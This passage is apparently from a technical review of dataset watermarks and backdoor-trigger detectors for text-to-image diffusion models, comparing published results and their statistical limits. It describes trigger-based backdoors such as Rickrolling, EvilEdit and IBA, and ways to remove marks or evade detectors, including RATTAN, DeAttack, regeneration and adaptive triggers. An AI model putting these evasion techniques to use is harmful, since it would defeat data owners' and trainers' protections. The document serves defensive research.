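If the classifier never flags unmarked pictures, the test needs about 13 percent. The version without a trigger therefore fails at a marking rate of 10 percent and barely passes at 20 percent. The trigger version works at 2 percent, but only if the developer keeps the owner's captions.

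### Why a fine-tuned model may ignore the mark

Many developers don't keep the captions, because an automatic captioning model can write new ones. *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues) tested DIAGNOSIS on four datasets, with the original captions and with new ones from BLIP. The classifier flagged 92 to 100 percent of generated images when the models were trained with the original captions and 4 to 15 percent when they were trained with BLIP's, although the models imitated the datasets about as well in both cases.

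Part of this drop may come from the marking rate. If the trigger version used the usual rate of 20 percent, a model that reproduced the warp exactly as often as it occurred in training would show it in only a fifth of its images. An infringer who keeps the captions can also find the trigger by looking for samples that the model learns unusually early, as CEAT2I does, and then cancel its effect.

Hidden messages did no better in a test by Li and colleagues, who put the same string of bits into every picture of a particular dog, using each of two older watermarks. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the pictures with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model one subject from a few pictures. The model drew the dog well after 100 to 200 training steps. After 500 steps, when it was starting to overfit, a decoder still got only about half of the bits right, as guessing would.

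Their explanation is that the model can already generate dogs, so fine-tuning mainly adds whatever distinguishes this dog, such as its fur and ears. A faint pattern unrelated to dogs is more like an accidental background, so the model doesn't learn it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their other tests without the trigger. In those, DIAGNOSIS worked well on Pokémon and faces and much worse on artworks and landscapes, perhaps because a bent outline can look like part of a character or a face but not part of a landscape.

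### SIREN makes the mark part of the subject

SIREN, the watermark that Li and colleagues published in 2025, uses a mark that the model should treat as part of what it is learning. For a picture $x$ with caption $c$, they call a mark $\delta$ relevant if adding it lowers the model's training loss:

$$L(x,c)-L(x+\delta,c)=\tau,\qquad \tau>0$$

For example, if the loss on a dog picture captioned "dog" falls from 0.12 to 0.10 when the owner adds the mark, then $\tau=0.02$. By this measure, the marked picture fits the word "dog" slightly better than the original did.

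A small network, trained to make $\tau$ as large as possible, produces a different mark for each picture. A second term in its training objective penalises colour changes that people would notice. Calculating the loss requires a diffusion model, and the owner can't know which one an infringer will use, so SIREN uses a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the unmarked pictures.

Another network, the extractor, learns to recognise the marks by turning each picture into a point and gathering the points of marked pictures into a small sphere. A picture's score is its squared distance from the centre, so a low score suggests a mark. When Li and colleagues tried an ordinary two-way classifier instead, on everyday photographs unlike its training data, the test wrongly reported a mark every time, even at a significance level of one in a billion, while the test using the sphere never did.

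To test a model, the owner scores 30 images from it and 30 from an innocent model given the same prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the score below which the fractions of the two groups differ most. For example, if 27 of the suspect images but only one of the innocent model's images score below 2, the gap is $27/30-1/30\approx0.87$. To be significant at a level of one in a billion, the gap must be about 0.8 or more, so the two groups' scores can hardly overlap.

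SIREN passed this test almost every time on four datasets. It also worked on four other base models, with captions from three different captioning programs, and on two commercial fine-tuning services, Replicate and Scenario, which reveal little about their methods. When only 1 percent of the Pokémon pictures carried a mark, the true positive rate was 94.2 percent, at a looser significance level of one in 10,000. SIREN was less effective on faces at low marking rates. Li and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion had already been trained on those faces before fine-tuning and so had less to learn from them.

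These rates come from drawing 30 images from a pool of 1,000, repeated 10,000 times, with only a few independently trained models tested for each result. They show that the choice of images hardly matters, but are weaker evidence of how often SIREN would fail on a new model. The "one in a billion" figure is similarly limited because it accounts only for the chance of drawing unusual images, and is valid only if the suspect's scores would otherwise match those of the innocent model. Li and colleagues tested three innocent models and found false positive rates close to or below the chosen level, but 10,000 draws can't confirm a rate of one in a billion.

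At a marking rate of 10 percent, ABL, the filter that removes samples with a low training loss, did no better than random selection at finding marked pictures, even though the mark was designed to be learned easily. Of the 42 pictures it removed, four were marked.

### SpectralCanary hides a faint picture in the broad shapes

*SpectralCanary* (Ho, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach that doesn't require a diffusion model to make the mark. The owner picks one secret picture, the canary (a picture of fruit in the paper's tests), and mixes a trace of it into every picture in the collection, leaving the captions unchanged.

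The mixing uses a Fourier transform. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light, shade and colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. If $X$ is the transform of a painting and $V$ that of the canary, the marked version is

$$\hat X = X+\alpha M\odot(V-X),\qquad M=e^{-r^2/(2c^2)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids entry by entry, $r$ is the frequency, $\alpha=0.02$ and $c=0.20$. At the lowest frequency $M$ is 1, so each value moves 2 percent of the way towards the canary's. If the canary's value is 300, a painting with 100 moves to 104 and one with 500 moves to 496. At $r=0.5$, where the detail is much finer, the shift is less than 0.1 percent. Each painting changes very little, but all of them move towards the same target.

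The owner trains a classifier on the original and marked versions of each picture. A suspect model then generates 30 images, and the owner averages the classifier's scores for them. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of two reference models, one trained on the marked collection and one on the unmarked originals.

#### Why low frequencies survive training

In ordinary pictures, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, while the noise that training adds is equally strong at every frequency. If $P(f)$ is the typical strength of frequency $f$, its signal-to-noise ratio at step $t$ is

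$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P(f)$$

Suppose $P$ is 100 for a low frequency and 1 for a high one. At a noisy step with $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the signal-to-noise ratios are about 1 and 0.01. The noise hides the fine detail, but the broad shapes are still partly visible and can carry a trace of the canary.

A model may still fail to learn a visible trace. With $w=\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$, Ho and colleagues show that the pressure to learn a shift at a given frequency is proportional to $w(1-w)$, which is largest when signal and noise are equally strong. In the example, this is 0.25 for the low frequency and 0.01 for the high one. At a cleaner step with $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the two values swap. A model can therefore learn either frequency at some stage, and the formula alone doesn't prove that low frequencies are better. The formula also describes pixels, whereas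 Stable Diffusion trains on compressed latents.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Ho and colleagues divided the frequencies into three equal groups and put the canary into one group at a time, with the same total change in each case. The table gives the share of individual images from marked models that the classifier caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent, averaged over three canaries:

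| Frequencies with the canary | Pokémon | Medical images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Middle | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| High | 75.4% | 9.7% |

Low frequencies worked best on both datasets. On Pokémon, high frequencies worked better than middle ones, so results don't steadily worsen as frequency increases.

The model also learns the trace early. Before fine-tuning, the classifier's AUROC was about 0.5, and after five of the 80 epochs it was 0.956. A detector like CEAT2I would probably still have trouble, because if every picture carries the mark, there is no clean group for comparison.

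#### Error rates

Ho and colleagues compared SpectralCanary with older watermarks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5. They trained some models on the marked pictures as published and others after one of three changes: new captions, random crops and flips with small colour shifts, or regeneration, in which another diffusion model redraws every training picture. Each setting had five models trained on marked data and five on clean data. The table gives the accuracy for version 1.5, then 3.5, and guessing would score 50 percent:

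| Change to the training data | DIAGNOSIS | SIREN | SpectralCanary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% / 63.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| New captions | 50.0% / 73.1% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Crops, flips and colour shifts | 100% / 88.6% | 52.3% / 50.0% | 99.6% / 58.5% |
| Regeneration | 100% / 65.0% | 99.7% / 50.0% | 100% / 100% |

Averaged over the eight settings, SpectralCanary detected 89.5 percent of the marked models. Nearly all of its misses came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with crops and flips, where it detected only 17 percent. The classifier still caught 65.9 percent of individual images from that setting at a 1 percent false positive rate, so the trace had survived. But the models' scores had dropped, and most fell below the threshold, which was set using models trained without crops and flips. An owner who doesn't know how the infringer prepared the pictures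 can't easily adjust for this. Crops and flips are routine in training, so an infringer could defeat the test without meaning to.

SpectralCanary flagged none of the 40 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, and all of them were trained on the same Pokémon pictures. A model trained on another artist's work with a balance of light and colour similar to the canary's would be a harder test.

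Ho and colleagues marked every image in their main tests. They also marked smaller shares of the Pokémon set, including 10 percent, and found that individual images were easier to classify when the share was larger. They acknowledge that their results don't establish what happens when a marked collection is mixed into a much larger unmarked one. SIREN provides better evidence on that question. SpectralCanary is much faster, taking 0.39 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor, compared with 71 seconds on a graphics card for SIREN.

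### What a positive test shows

A positive test is evidence that a model trained on at least part of a collection. If a model learned from 600 of the painter's 1,000 marked pictures, its images might contain the canary about as often as if it had learned from all of them, and nothing in those images would identify the 600. A flagged image isn't evidence that the model copied a particular painting, because every painting carries the same canary. SIREN gives each picture its own mark, but its extractor maps all the marks into one sphere, so its score doesn't distinguish them.

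The mark may also reach a model indirectly. Lu and colleagues found that triggers can survive in generated pictures and pass to a classifier trained on them. A watermark might spread in the same way, so a model trained on pictures from somebody else's marked model could test positive even if its developer never had the painter's files. Li and colleagues add that a positive result doesn't show that the accuser owns the rights to the data. Ho and colleagues recommend combining it with independent evidence before making any legal decision.

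Watermarks don't help with pictures that are already online without one, since an infringer can use those copies. Two recent tests work without a planted mark. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2025) combines several weak signs that pictures were in the training set. For example, a model tends to predict noise slightly better on pictures it was trained on, but the difference is too small to judge one picture reliably. CDI measures these signs on the owner's published pictures and on similar pictures the owner never released, then compares the two groups with a statistical test. With as few as 70 pictures, it can reach a confidence above 99 percent.

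*RECOVER* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify individual pictures used in fine-tuning. As Ho and colleagues describe it, the method adds noise to a picture and checks how well the model reconstructs it, because models reconstruct training pictures more accurately than other pictures. The method doesn't need the model from before fine-tuning.

| Test | Signal | Access to the suspect model | Pictures needed |
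|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, SpectralCanary | Planted mark in generated images | Prompts only | 30 generated images, and a marked collection |
| CDI | Small differences in noise prediction, combined | Running the model on chosen pictures | About 70 published ones, plus unpublished ones for comparison |
| RECOVER | How well a picture survives reconstruction | Running the model on chosen pictures | Judges one picture at a time |

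A painter who can only type prompts into a website would therefore need a planted mark. If the model's weights are public, CDI could support a claim about her whole collection, and RECOVER could support a claim about a particular painting. CDI needs unpublished pictures, which is an obstacle for artists who post everything they make. Unpublished pictures from a different period could also differ from the published ones for reasons unrelated to training.

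### Weakening the mark after training

The first relevant removal study, *Exploiting Watermark-Based Defense Mechanisms in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Datta, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tried to remove the watermark from a marked model with a method called RATTAN. An ordinary diffusion model redraws a few of the protected pictures, keeping the subject and layout but losing fine details such as the warp. The infringer then continues training the marked model on the redrawn pictures.

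They tested three watermarks and report a detection accuracy of 50 percent for all of them afterwards, equivalent to guessing. For two of the three, however, accuracy was already 50 percent before removal, because the models hadn't learned the marks. Only the DIAGNOSIS results show an effect of RATTAN. The table gives the number of marked models detected out of ten and, in brackets, the average share of their images that the classifier flagged:

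| Dataset and version | Before RATTAN | After RATTAN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pokémon, no trigger | 10 (83%) | 0 (33%) |
| Pokémon, trigger | 10 (100%) | 0 (17%) |
| Naruto, no trigger | 7 (79%) | 0 (36%) |
| Naruto, trigger | 10 (91%) | 0 (25%) |
| Faces, no trigger | 10 (100%) | 0 (49%) |
| Faces, trigger | 10 (100%) | 0 (30%) |

The mark became much weaker, and image quality stayed about the same or improved. But the zeros don't follow from the original DIAGNOSIS test. With 50 images and a classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of unmarked pictures, that test declares a match when about 16 percent of the images are flagged, and every average in the last column is above this. For all ten face models without a trigger to go undetected, either the classifier flagged about a third of unmarked pictures or Datta and colleagues used a stricter rule for declaring a match. An owner with a good classifier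 might still detect many of these models.

Simple edits to the training pictures, such as cropping or brightening, had much less effect, and DIAGNOSIS still detected 70 to 100 percent of the marked models. When Datta and colleagues trained new models entirely on redrawn pictures, DIAGNOSIS detected 10 percent of them, but the generated images were much worse. RATTAN avoids most of that damage because the model has already learned the fine details from the original pictures.

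### A benchmark of four watermarks

For a wider comparison, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, tested DIAGNOSIS, SIREN and two watermarks that hide messages, DiffusionShield and WatermarkDM. They used four ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without training the text encoder. On a set of celebrity faces, the detection accuracies were as follows, with the text encoder frozen first and trained second:

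| Watermark | Standard fine-tuning | LoRA | DreamBooth | Textual inversion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffusionShield | 99.8% / 100% | 99.0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 100% |
| WatermarkDM | 98.4% / 95.3% | 96.9% / 93.8% | 95.3% / 90.6% | 96.9% / 92.2% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 64% / 92% | 40% / 46% | 20% / 84% | 36% / 50% |
| SIREN | 55.3% / 54.6% | 55.0% / 54.1% | 55.8% / 54.6% | 53.8% / 54.0% |

DiffusionShield also scored close to 100 percent on Pokémon and on paintings. WatermarkDM did well on Pokémon, but on paintings it dropped to 71 percent with LoRA and 51 percent with DreamBooth, even with the text encoder frozen.

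These scores are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report the detectors' results on images from clean models. DiffusionShield's results are suspiciously good. Each run used only ten training pictures, and textual inversion learns only a vector for one new word, yet the decoder recovered the hidden message almost perfectly. A decoder that found the message in every image, including those from clean models, would get the same scores.

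DIAGNOSIS has the opposite problem. Its scores appear to be the share of images flagged, and its test can count a share as low as 13 to 16 percent as a detection. A score of 40 percent might therefore be a clear detection, but it is impossible to tell without a false positive rate for comparison.

SIREN's scores conflict with the near-perfect results from its creators and from Ho and colleagues. Ten pictures may have been too few, since SIREN works only when the model has enough data to learn the subject. The scoring may also be at fault. Every SIREN score is a multiple of 1/2,400, as it would be if the benchmark read 48 bits from each of 50 images. But SIREN as published hides no bits, and its test compares distances. If the benchmark treated the extractor's output as a message, a score near 50 percent is weak evidence about whether SIREN works.

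#### Smaller marked shares and processed images

Wang and colleagues also tested marking only 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the face pictures. DiffusionShield scored close to 100 percent at every rate. With the text encoder frozen, WatermarkDM scored 78 to 98 percent at a marking rate of 40 percent, although they conclude that it can't trace a partly marked set. They also write that DIAGNOSIS became much less accurate, but three of its four scores with the text encoder frozen were higher at 80 percent marked than at 100 percent. Each run used ten pictures, so a marking rate of 20 percent means two marked pictures, and some of this variation is probably chance.

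Blurring, heavy JPEG compression and added noise didn't remove the stronger marks. After these changes to the training pictures, DiffusionShield scored 82 to 100 percent and WatermarkDM 89 to 100 percent, while SIREN stayed near 50 percent. DIAGNOSIS ranged from 16 to 100 percent, and several of its scores went up. After JPEG compression, for example, its score for textual inversion rose from 36 to 90 percent. Compression can't strengthen the warp that DIAGNOSIS uses as its mark, so the classifier may have been detecting compression damage.

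#### What the removal method achieved

Wang and colleagues also propose a removal method, DeAttack, which deliberately degrades each training picture and then repairs it with a network made for restoring photographs. They conclude that it can remove dataset watermarks completely. Their main results, for LoRA on the faces, don't support this:

| Watermark | Before removal | After removal, three variants |
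|---|---:|---:|
| DiffusionShield | 99.0% | 98.4–100% |
| WatermarkDM | 96.9% | 48.4–56.3% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40.0% | 68.0–78.0% |
| SIREN | 55.0% | 52.2–52.4% |

Only WatermarkDM's detection accuracy clearly fell to the level of guessing. An older method, which regenerates pictures with a diffusion model, did about as well, reducing it to 54.7 percent. SIREN's accuracy was already near 50 percent before removal, and DIAGNOSIS's rose afterward. In further tests on SDXL, accuracy fell from 70–98 percent to 49–59 percent, but Wang and colleagues don't say which watermark they used, so those results can't be extended to the other three.

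### Newer watermarks against removal

Ho and colleagues didn't test SpectralCanary against RATTAN or DeAttack, but they did test it against regeneration, which also replaces the training pictures with redrawn versions. SpectralCanary still identified every marked model. A redrawn picture keeps its broad areas of light and colour, which contain the canary. SIREN survived regeneration on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on version 3.5 it missed all the marked models.

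The SpectralCanary paper also tested three attacks designed specifically against its method, for an infringer who knows the method but not the canary. Two replace some of each picture's low frequencies with those of unrelated pictures, and the third estimates what all the marked pictures have in common and subtracts it. Mild versions left most of the trace in place. Even the most effective attack raised the FID by more than 25 points, a large loss of quality, before detection fell close to the level for clean models. The protection depends on keeping the canary and the settings secret, because an infringer who obtained both could undo the mixing almost exactly.

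An infringer might also train a detector on examples, as LightShed does for Nightshade. Only the canary is secret, so anybody can use the public marking method to make before-and-after pairs with other canaries. Ho and colleagues leave learned removal to future work. Li and colleagues tested a similar attack on SIREN. They gave the infringer a marking network trained on other pictures and trained a second network to reverse it. SIREN's true positive rate stayed at 100 percent, even when those pictures came from the other half of the same Pokémon set. Li and colleagues suspect that the marks depend too much on the individual pictures for the reversal to carry over.

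## What the reported scores mean for a real dataset

Most tests of prompt detectors use equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, and in the main CEAT2I tests a fifth of the training pairs were marked. A web dataset might contain only a hundred marked pairs in a million. Even if a detector does very well in the published tests, almost all the pairs it flags in a web dataset like this could be clean.

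### Precision when marks are rare

Let $\pi$ be the marking rate, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. The precision is

$$P=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this to a detector with a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Samples | Marked | Marked samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
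| 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

To find the false positive rate that gives a desired precision, rearrange the formula:

$$F=T\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

With 100 marked samples in a million, a precision of 50 percent requires no more than one false alarm per 10,500 clean samples. A precision of 90 percent requires no more than one per 95,000, and returning to 96 percent requires no more than about one per 250,000.

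The published tests are too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as one in 10,500. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ clean samples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate of one in 10,500 would therefore take about 31,500 clean samples with no false alarms. The tests used 3,000 clean prompts for T2IShield (Wang et al.), 1,000 per attack for NDDL (Li et al.), and 500 for SET (Li et al.).

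A trainer could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss more triggers. If NDDL's scores followed a bell curve, a threshold about 3.7 standard deviations above the clean mean would give one false alarm in 10,500. But each score is the highest of several averages, so very high scores are probably more common than a bell curve predicts.

The next table converts some published results to lower marking rates. It assumes that each test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

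| Detector and attack | Reported precision | Precision with 20% marked | Precision with 100 marked in a million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T2IShield threshold, Rickrolling | 92.5% | 76% | 0.12% |
| T2IShield classifier, Rickrolling | 96.6% | 88% | 0.28% |
| T2IShield classifier, VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 50% | 0.04% |
| UFID, VillanDiffusion (faces) | 92% | 74% | 0.11% |

NDDL's 99 percent accuracy on BadT2I is among the best results. But if its errors were split evenly between the two groups, its precision on the million samples would still be only about 1 percent.

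### When a trainer can accept low precision

A trainer who only wants to clean a dataset may care about how many marked samples remain, not about precision. In the million-sample example, deleting everything the detector flags removes about 1 percent of the clean data and 95 marked samples, leaving five. Shan and colleagues needed about 50 Nightshade pairs for a strong effect, so five would probably do little.

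Deleting every flagged sample works if clean data are plentiful and the false alarms are spread evenly. If the detector tends to flag one unusual subject, the trainer could lose most of the pictures of it. Every deletion matters in a fine-tuning set of 20 pictures. A precision of 1% is also unacceptable if the trainer wants to accuse the people who supplied the flagged files, since 99 out of 100 flagged samples would be clean.

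A trainer might still be able to find the trigger in an imprecise list because it recurs across the poisoned captions. Suppose the trigger is an invisible character that appears in 100 captions, and the detector flags 95 of them. If a harmless word appeared in 100 captions, the detector would flag about one. Even if the trigger were "university" and 1,000 clean captions also contained it, the detector would flag about 9.5 percent of the captions with that word, compared with 1 percent of the others. The trainer could rank words by how often the detector flags their captions, then inspect the top few. CEAT2I does something similar when it picks the most frequent candidate trigger. Ranking words this way is untested on a large dataset, and it would fail if false alarms also clustered around certain words or if the trigger were a sentence structure.

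### One detector, several sets of scores

Later papers report very different results for T2IShield and UFID. T2IShield's own paper gives F1 scores but no AUROC. The next table lists the AUROC that three later papers report for T2IShield, with each paper named after the detector it introduced. The NDDL paper doesn't specify which version of T2IShield it used.

| Attack | Threshold, DAA paper | Threshold, SET paper | Classifier, DAA paper | Classifier, SET paper | Version not stated, NDDL paper |
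|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.861 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.889 | 0.733 | 0.958 | 0.961 | – |
| EvilEdit | 0.571 | 0.363 | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.858 |
| IBA | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.815 | 0.055 | – |
| BadT2I | 0.599 | 0.723 | 0.503 | 0.998 | 0.846 |

(DAA is Dynamic Attention Analysis.) UFID's results vary about as much:

| Attack | UFID paper | DAA paper | SET paper | NDDL paper |
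|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 0.87–0.91 | 0.983 | 0.374 | 0.617 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.94–0.96 | 0.994 | 0.999 | – |
| EvilEdit | – | 0.531 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| IBA | – | 0.656 | 0.137 | – |
| BadT2I | – | 0.701 | 0.287 | 0.714 |

#### The choice of attacks

T2IShield's classifier had an average F1 score of 88.9 percent in its own paper but 37.5 percent in the DAA paper, which tested it on more attacks. The original average covers only Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. On those two attacks, the classifier averaged 92.8 percent in the DAA paper, slightly better than the original result. The entire drop comes from EvilEdit, IBA and BadT2I, which the original paper did not test.

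Papers can use the same attack name for different tests. The classifier's AUROC on BadT2I is 0.503 in the DAA paper, where the attack replaces one object with a similar one, and 0.998 in the SET paper. The SET paper's description of its experiments doesn't specify whether the target was a patch, an object or a style. A larger target could explain much of the gap.

#### The prompts in each group

The choice of clean prompts also matters. In the DAA tests, the clean and triggered prompts were nearly the same apart from the trigger. T2IShield balanced prompt length when setting its threshold, which suggests that length affects the score.

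In the SET paper, the classifier's AUROC on IBA is 0.055, far below chance. A clean prompt scored as more suspicious than a triggered one about 94 percent of the time, so the scores separated the two groups well but in the wrong direction. Differences in sentence structure or length could be responsible, as could IBA's training penalty. A user who doesn't know which attack was used wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

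Failed attacks can also lower the scores. The DAA tests excluded triggered prompts that didn't produce the target, while the SET paper describes no such filter. In two other studies, EvilEdit succeeded on 76 to 80 percent of triggered prompts. If the failed prompts behave like clean ones, even a detector that perfectly recognises an active backdoor can only reach an AUROC of about 0.9.

#### The threshold

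Some low F1 scores come from a poor threshold. In the DAA paper, UFID's AUROC on VillanDiffusion was 0.994, but its F1 score was only 65.7 percent. That would happen, for example, if it missed half of the triggered prompts and raised no false alarms. Wang and colleagues had set its threshold at 0.776 using 3,000 clean prompts from DiffusionDB, whose prompts differ from the face captions that VillanDiffusion uses. (UFID's published formula can't produce a score above 0.5, so they must have used a different scale, probably the plain average similarity. This wouldn't affect the AUROC.)

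T2IShield had the same problem in the SET paper. Its threshold version ranked Rickrolling prompts almost perfectly but was only 85.7 percent accurate, so a trainer will probably need to set a new threshold for each model and type of caption.

The AUROC values in NDDL's comparison probably come from yes-or-no verdicts. If so, its 0.861 for T2IShield on Rickrolling isn't comparable with the 0.999 in the other papers.

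#### Fitting a detector to known attacks

UFID, SET and NDDL set their thresholds using only clean prompts, whereas T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis rely on examples of known attacks. Using only clean prompts is closer to the situation of a trainer who doesn't know the attack.

Wang and colleagues also fitted their detector to one attack at a time. When fitted to either Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, the graph version had an average AUROC of about 0.903 across all five attacks, compared with 0.877 when fitted to all five. When fitted to any of the other three, it did worse than the simple version. The choice of known attack can therefore matter more than the number of known attacks.

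These explanations don't account for all the differences. The SET and NDDL papers both used "beautiful cat" as EvilEdit's trigger, yet T2IShield scored at most 0.450 in one and 0.858 in the other. UFID's scores on Rickrolling, 0.374 in the SET paper and 0.983 in the DAA paper, are also hard to reconcile. Comparing detectors within one paper is safer than comparing scores from different papers.

### From U-Nets to transformers

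Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. The table lists the models researchers have tested each detector on, including those in the later comparisons described above.

| Detector | U-Net models | Transformer models |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, SDXL | None |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, Realistic Vision 6 | None |
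| SET | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None |
| CEAT2I | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None |
| UFID | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α |
| NaviT2I | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5, PixArt-α |
| TNC-Detect | Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α |

Moving a detector between U-Net models seems fairly easy. Wang and colleagues fitted Dynamic Attention Analysis on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then put a text encoder with a Rickrolling backdoor into version 1.5 and Realistic Vision 6, a heavily fine-tuned model. Without adjustment, the graph version of the detector still had an F1 and AUROC above 90 percent on both models.

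Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are a bigger change because they have no separate cross-attention layers. They put the text tokens and image regions into one sequence, where each can attend to all the others. The closest thing to a cross-attention map is the part of the attention matrix that connects image regions to text tokens, but its values mean something different. An image region's weights on the text tokens add up to 1 in a U-Net's cross-attention layer, but to less than 1 in joint attention, because the region also gives weight to image regions.

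For example, suppose a region in a U-Net gives "dog" a weight of 0.6 and "beach" 0.4. If a joint layer leaves only 30 percent of the weight for text, those weights become 0.18 and 0.12. If this happened in every region, T2IShield's measure of how much the maps differ would also shrink to 30 percent of its original value. A clean prompt that scored 5 would then score 1.5, below the threshold of 2.5, so T2IShield would flag it.

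Rescaling the weights could fix that, but joint attention also changes the text vectors from layer to layer, so a trigger's influence could spread into the vectors for other words before the image regions use them. SET's reliance on U-Net layers with a 16-by-16 grid is a further problem. CEAT2I uses a convolutional layer near the end of the U-Net to find the trigger, so it would need a replacement layer.

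Li and colleagues tested attention measurements on joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where NDDL used attention features from the joint layers alongside its other measurements. The table gives AUROC scores. The attack is Rickrolling except on PixArt-α, where the paper doesn't name it. PixArt-α is also a transformer, but it keeps separate cross-attention layers.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-α |
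|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UFID | 0.617 | 0.565 | 0.401 | 0.506 |
| T2IShield | 0.861 | 0.818 | – | – |
| NaviT2I | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| NDDL | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.927 | 0.917 |

NDDL lost some accuracy but still worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also identified every trigger token in 87.5 percent of the prompts triggered by the Rickrolling attack, compared with 96 percent on version 1.5. But these results don't show how much the attention features contributed, because the paper gives no attention-only score for a transformer. Rickrolling is also one of the easiest attacks to detect from attention maps. These comparisons didn't include T2IShield, Dynamic Attention Analysis or SET on a transformer, and no test in either table used FLUX.

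### Computing cost

Detectors also differ greatly in how much computation they need per sample. The table estimates the time on one RTX 4090 graphics card. The times for prompt detectors are based on measurements by Wang and colleagues. The estimate for the file check assumes 100 pictures per second, and the CEAT2I estimate assumes that training on a pair once takes as much computation as three noise predictions.

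| Method | Work per sample | 800 pairs | One million pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| File check | One pass through a small network | 8 seconds | 3 hours |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, graph version | 6 denoising steps | 5 minutes | 5 days |
| CEAT2I | 30 epochs of fine-tuning | 40 minutes | 1 month |
| T2IShield | 50 denoising steps | 43 minutes | 37 days |
| UFID with 15 pictures | 750 denoising steps | 10 hours | 18 months |

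UFID recommends generating four pictures per prompt instead of 15, which would cut the time the check takes to about a quarter. Generating several pictures at once can save more time. On the small CIFAR-10 model that Guan and colleagues timed, the full check took 2.1 seconds per sample, compared with 0.8 seconds for ordinary generation.

The table leaves out the time needed to train the model that a prompt detector examines. For a small fine-tuning set, this training takes longer than the scan. By the same estimate, training on 800 pairs for 100 epochs takes about two hours. A trainer who uses T2IShield to clean the set would train for those two hours, scan the captions for 43 minutes, then train again on the remaining pairs for nearly two more hours.

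For web datasets, scanning takes more compute relative to training, because developers usually train on each image-caption pair only a few times. Generating a picture with 50 steps and guidance takes 100 noise predictions, about as much compute as training on one pair for 33 epochs. Scanning every caption with T2IShield could therefore take far more compute than the original training run. The graph version of Dynamic Attention Analysis takes about as much as four epochs.

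CEAT2I requires little extra computation from an infringer on a small dataset, because its 30 epochs are part of the fine-tuning the infringer already wants to do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extracting features and finding the trigger add some computation. On a web dataset, however, training may end long before epoch 30, when their detector worked best.

For the 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, T2IShield would take about 60 years on one GPU, or 22 days on a thousand. A trainer could instead screen all the files with a faster check and run T2IShield only on the most suspicious 1 percent. For a million pairs, this would reduce T2IShield's time to about nine hours on one GPU. But the first check might miss some marked samples, such as an image with a small patch in the corner, and T2IShield would then never examine them.

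### Which detectors have faced an adaptive adversary

None of these numbers measures how a detector performs against someone who knows how it works. The table includes tests by other groups and tests of data owners' watermarks, where the opponent is an infringer.

| Detector | Countermeasure tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LightShed | An irregular noise pattern from an outside group | Detection rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade |
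| CEAT2I | A trigger optimised to reduce the difference in features | Watermark survived for 3.4% of triggered prompts |
| T2IShield | None in its main experiments; IBA later added a penalty on unusual attention maps | Flagged at most 3% of triggered prompts |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | EvilEdit without its edit to the end-of-text token | AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.828 |
| UFID | Ordinary images mixed with the target, in a small model without prompts | Detection weakened, but the attack soon failed |
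| TNC-Detect | A penalty on changes in the predicted noise, and backdoors limited to certain steps | Evasion damaged the pictures or the attack |
| SET | None | – |
| NDDL | None | – |
| DisDet | A noise pattern trained to pass the test | Nearly all triggered noise passed |
| SIREN | A network trained to reverse the marks | Still detected every time |
| SpectralCanary | Three attacks on the low frequencies | Evasion greatly reduced image quality |

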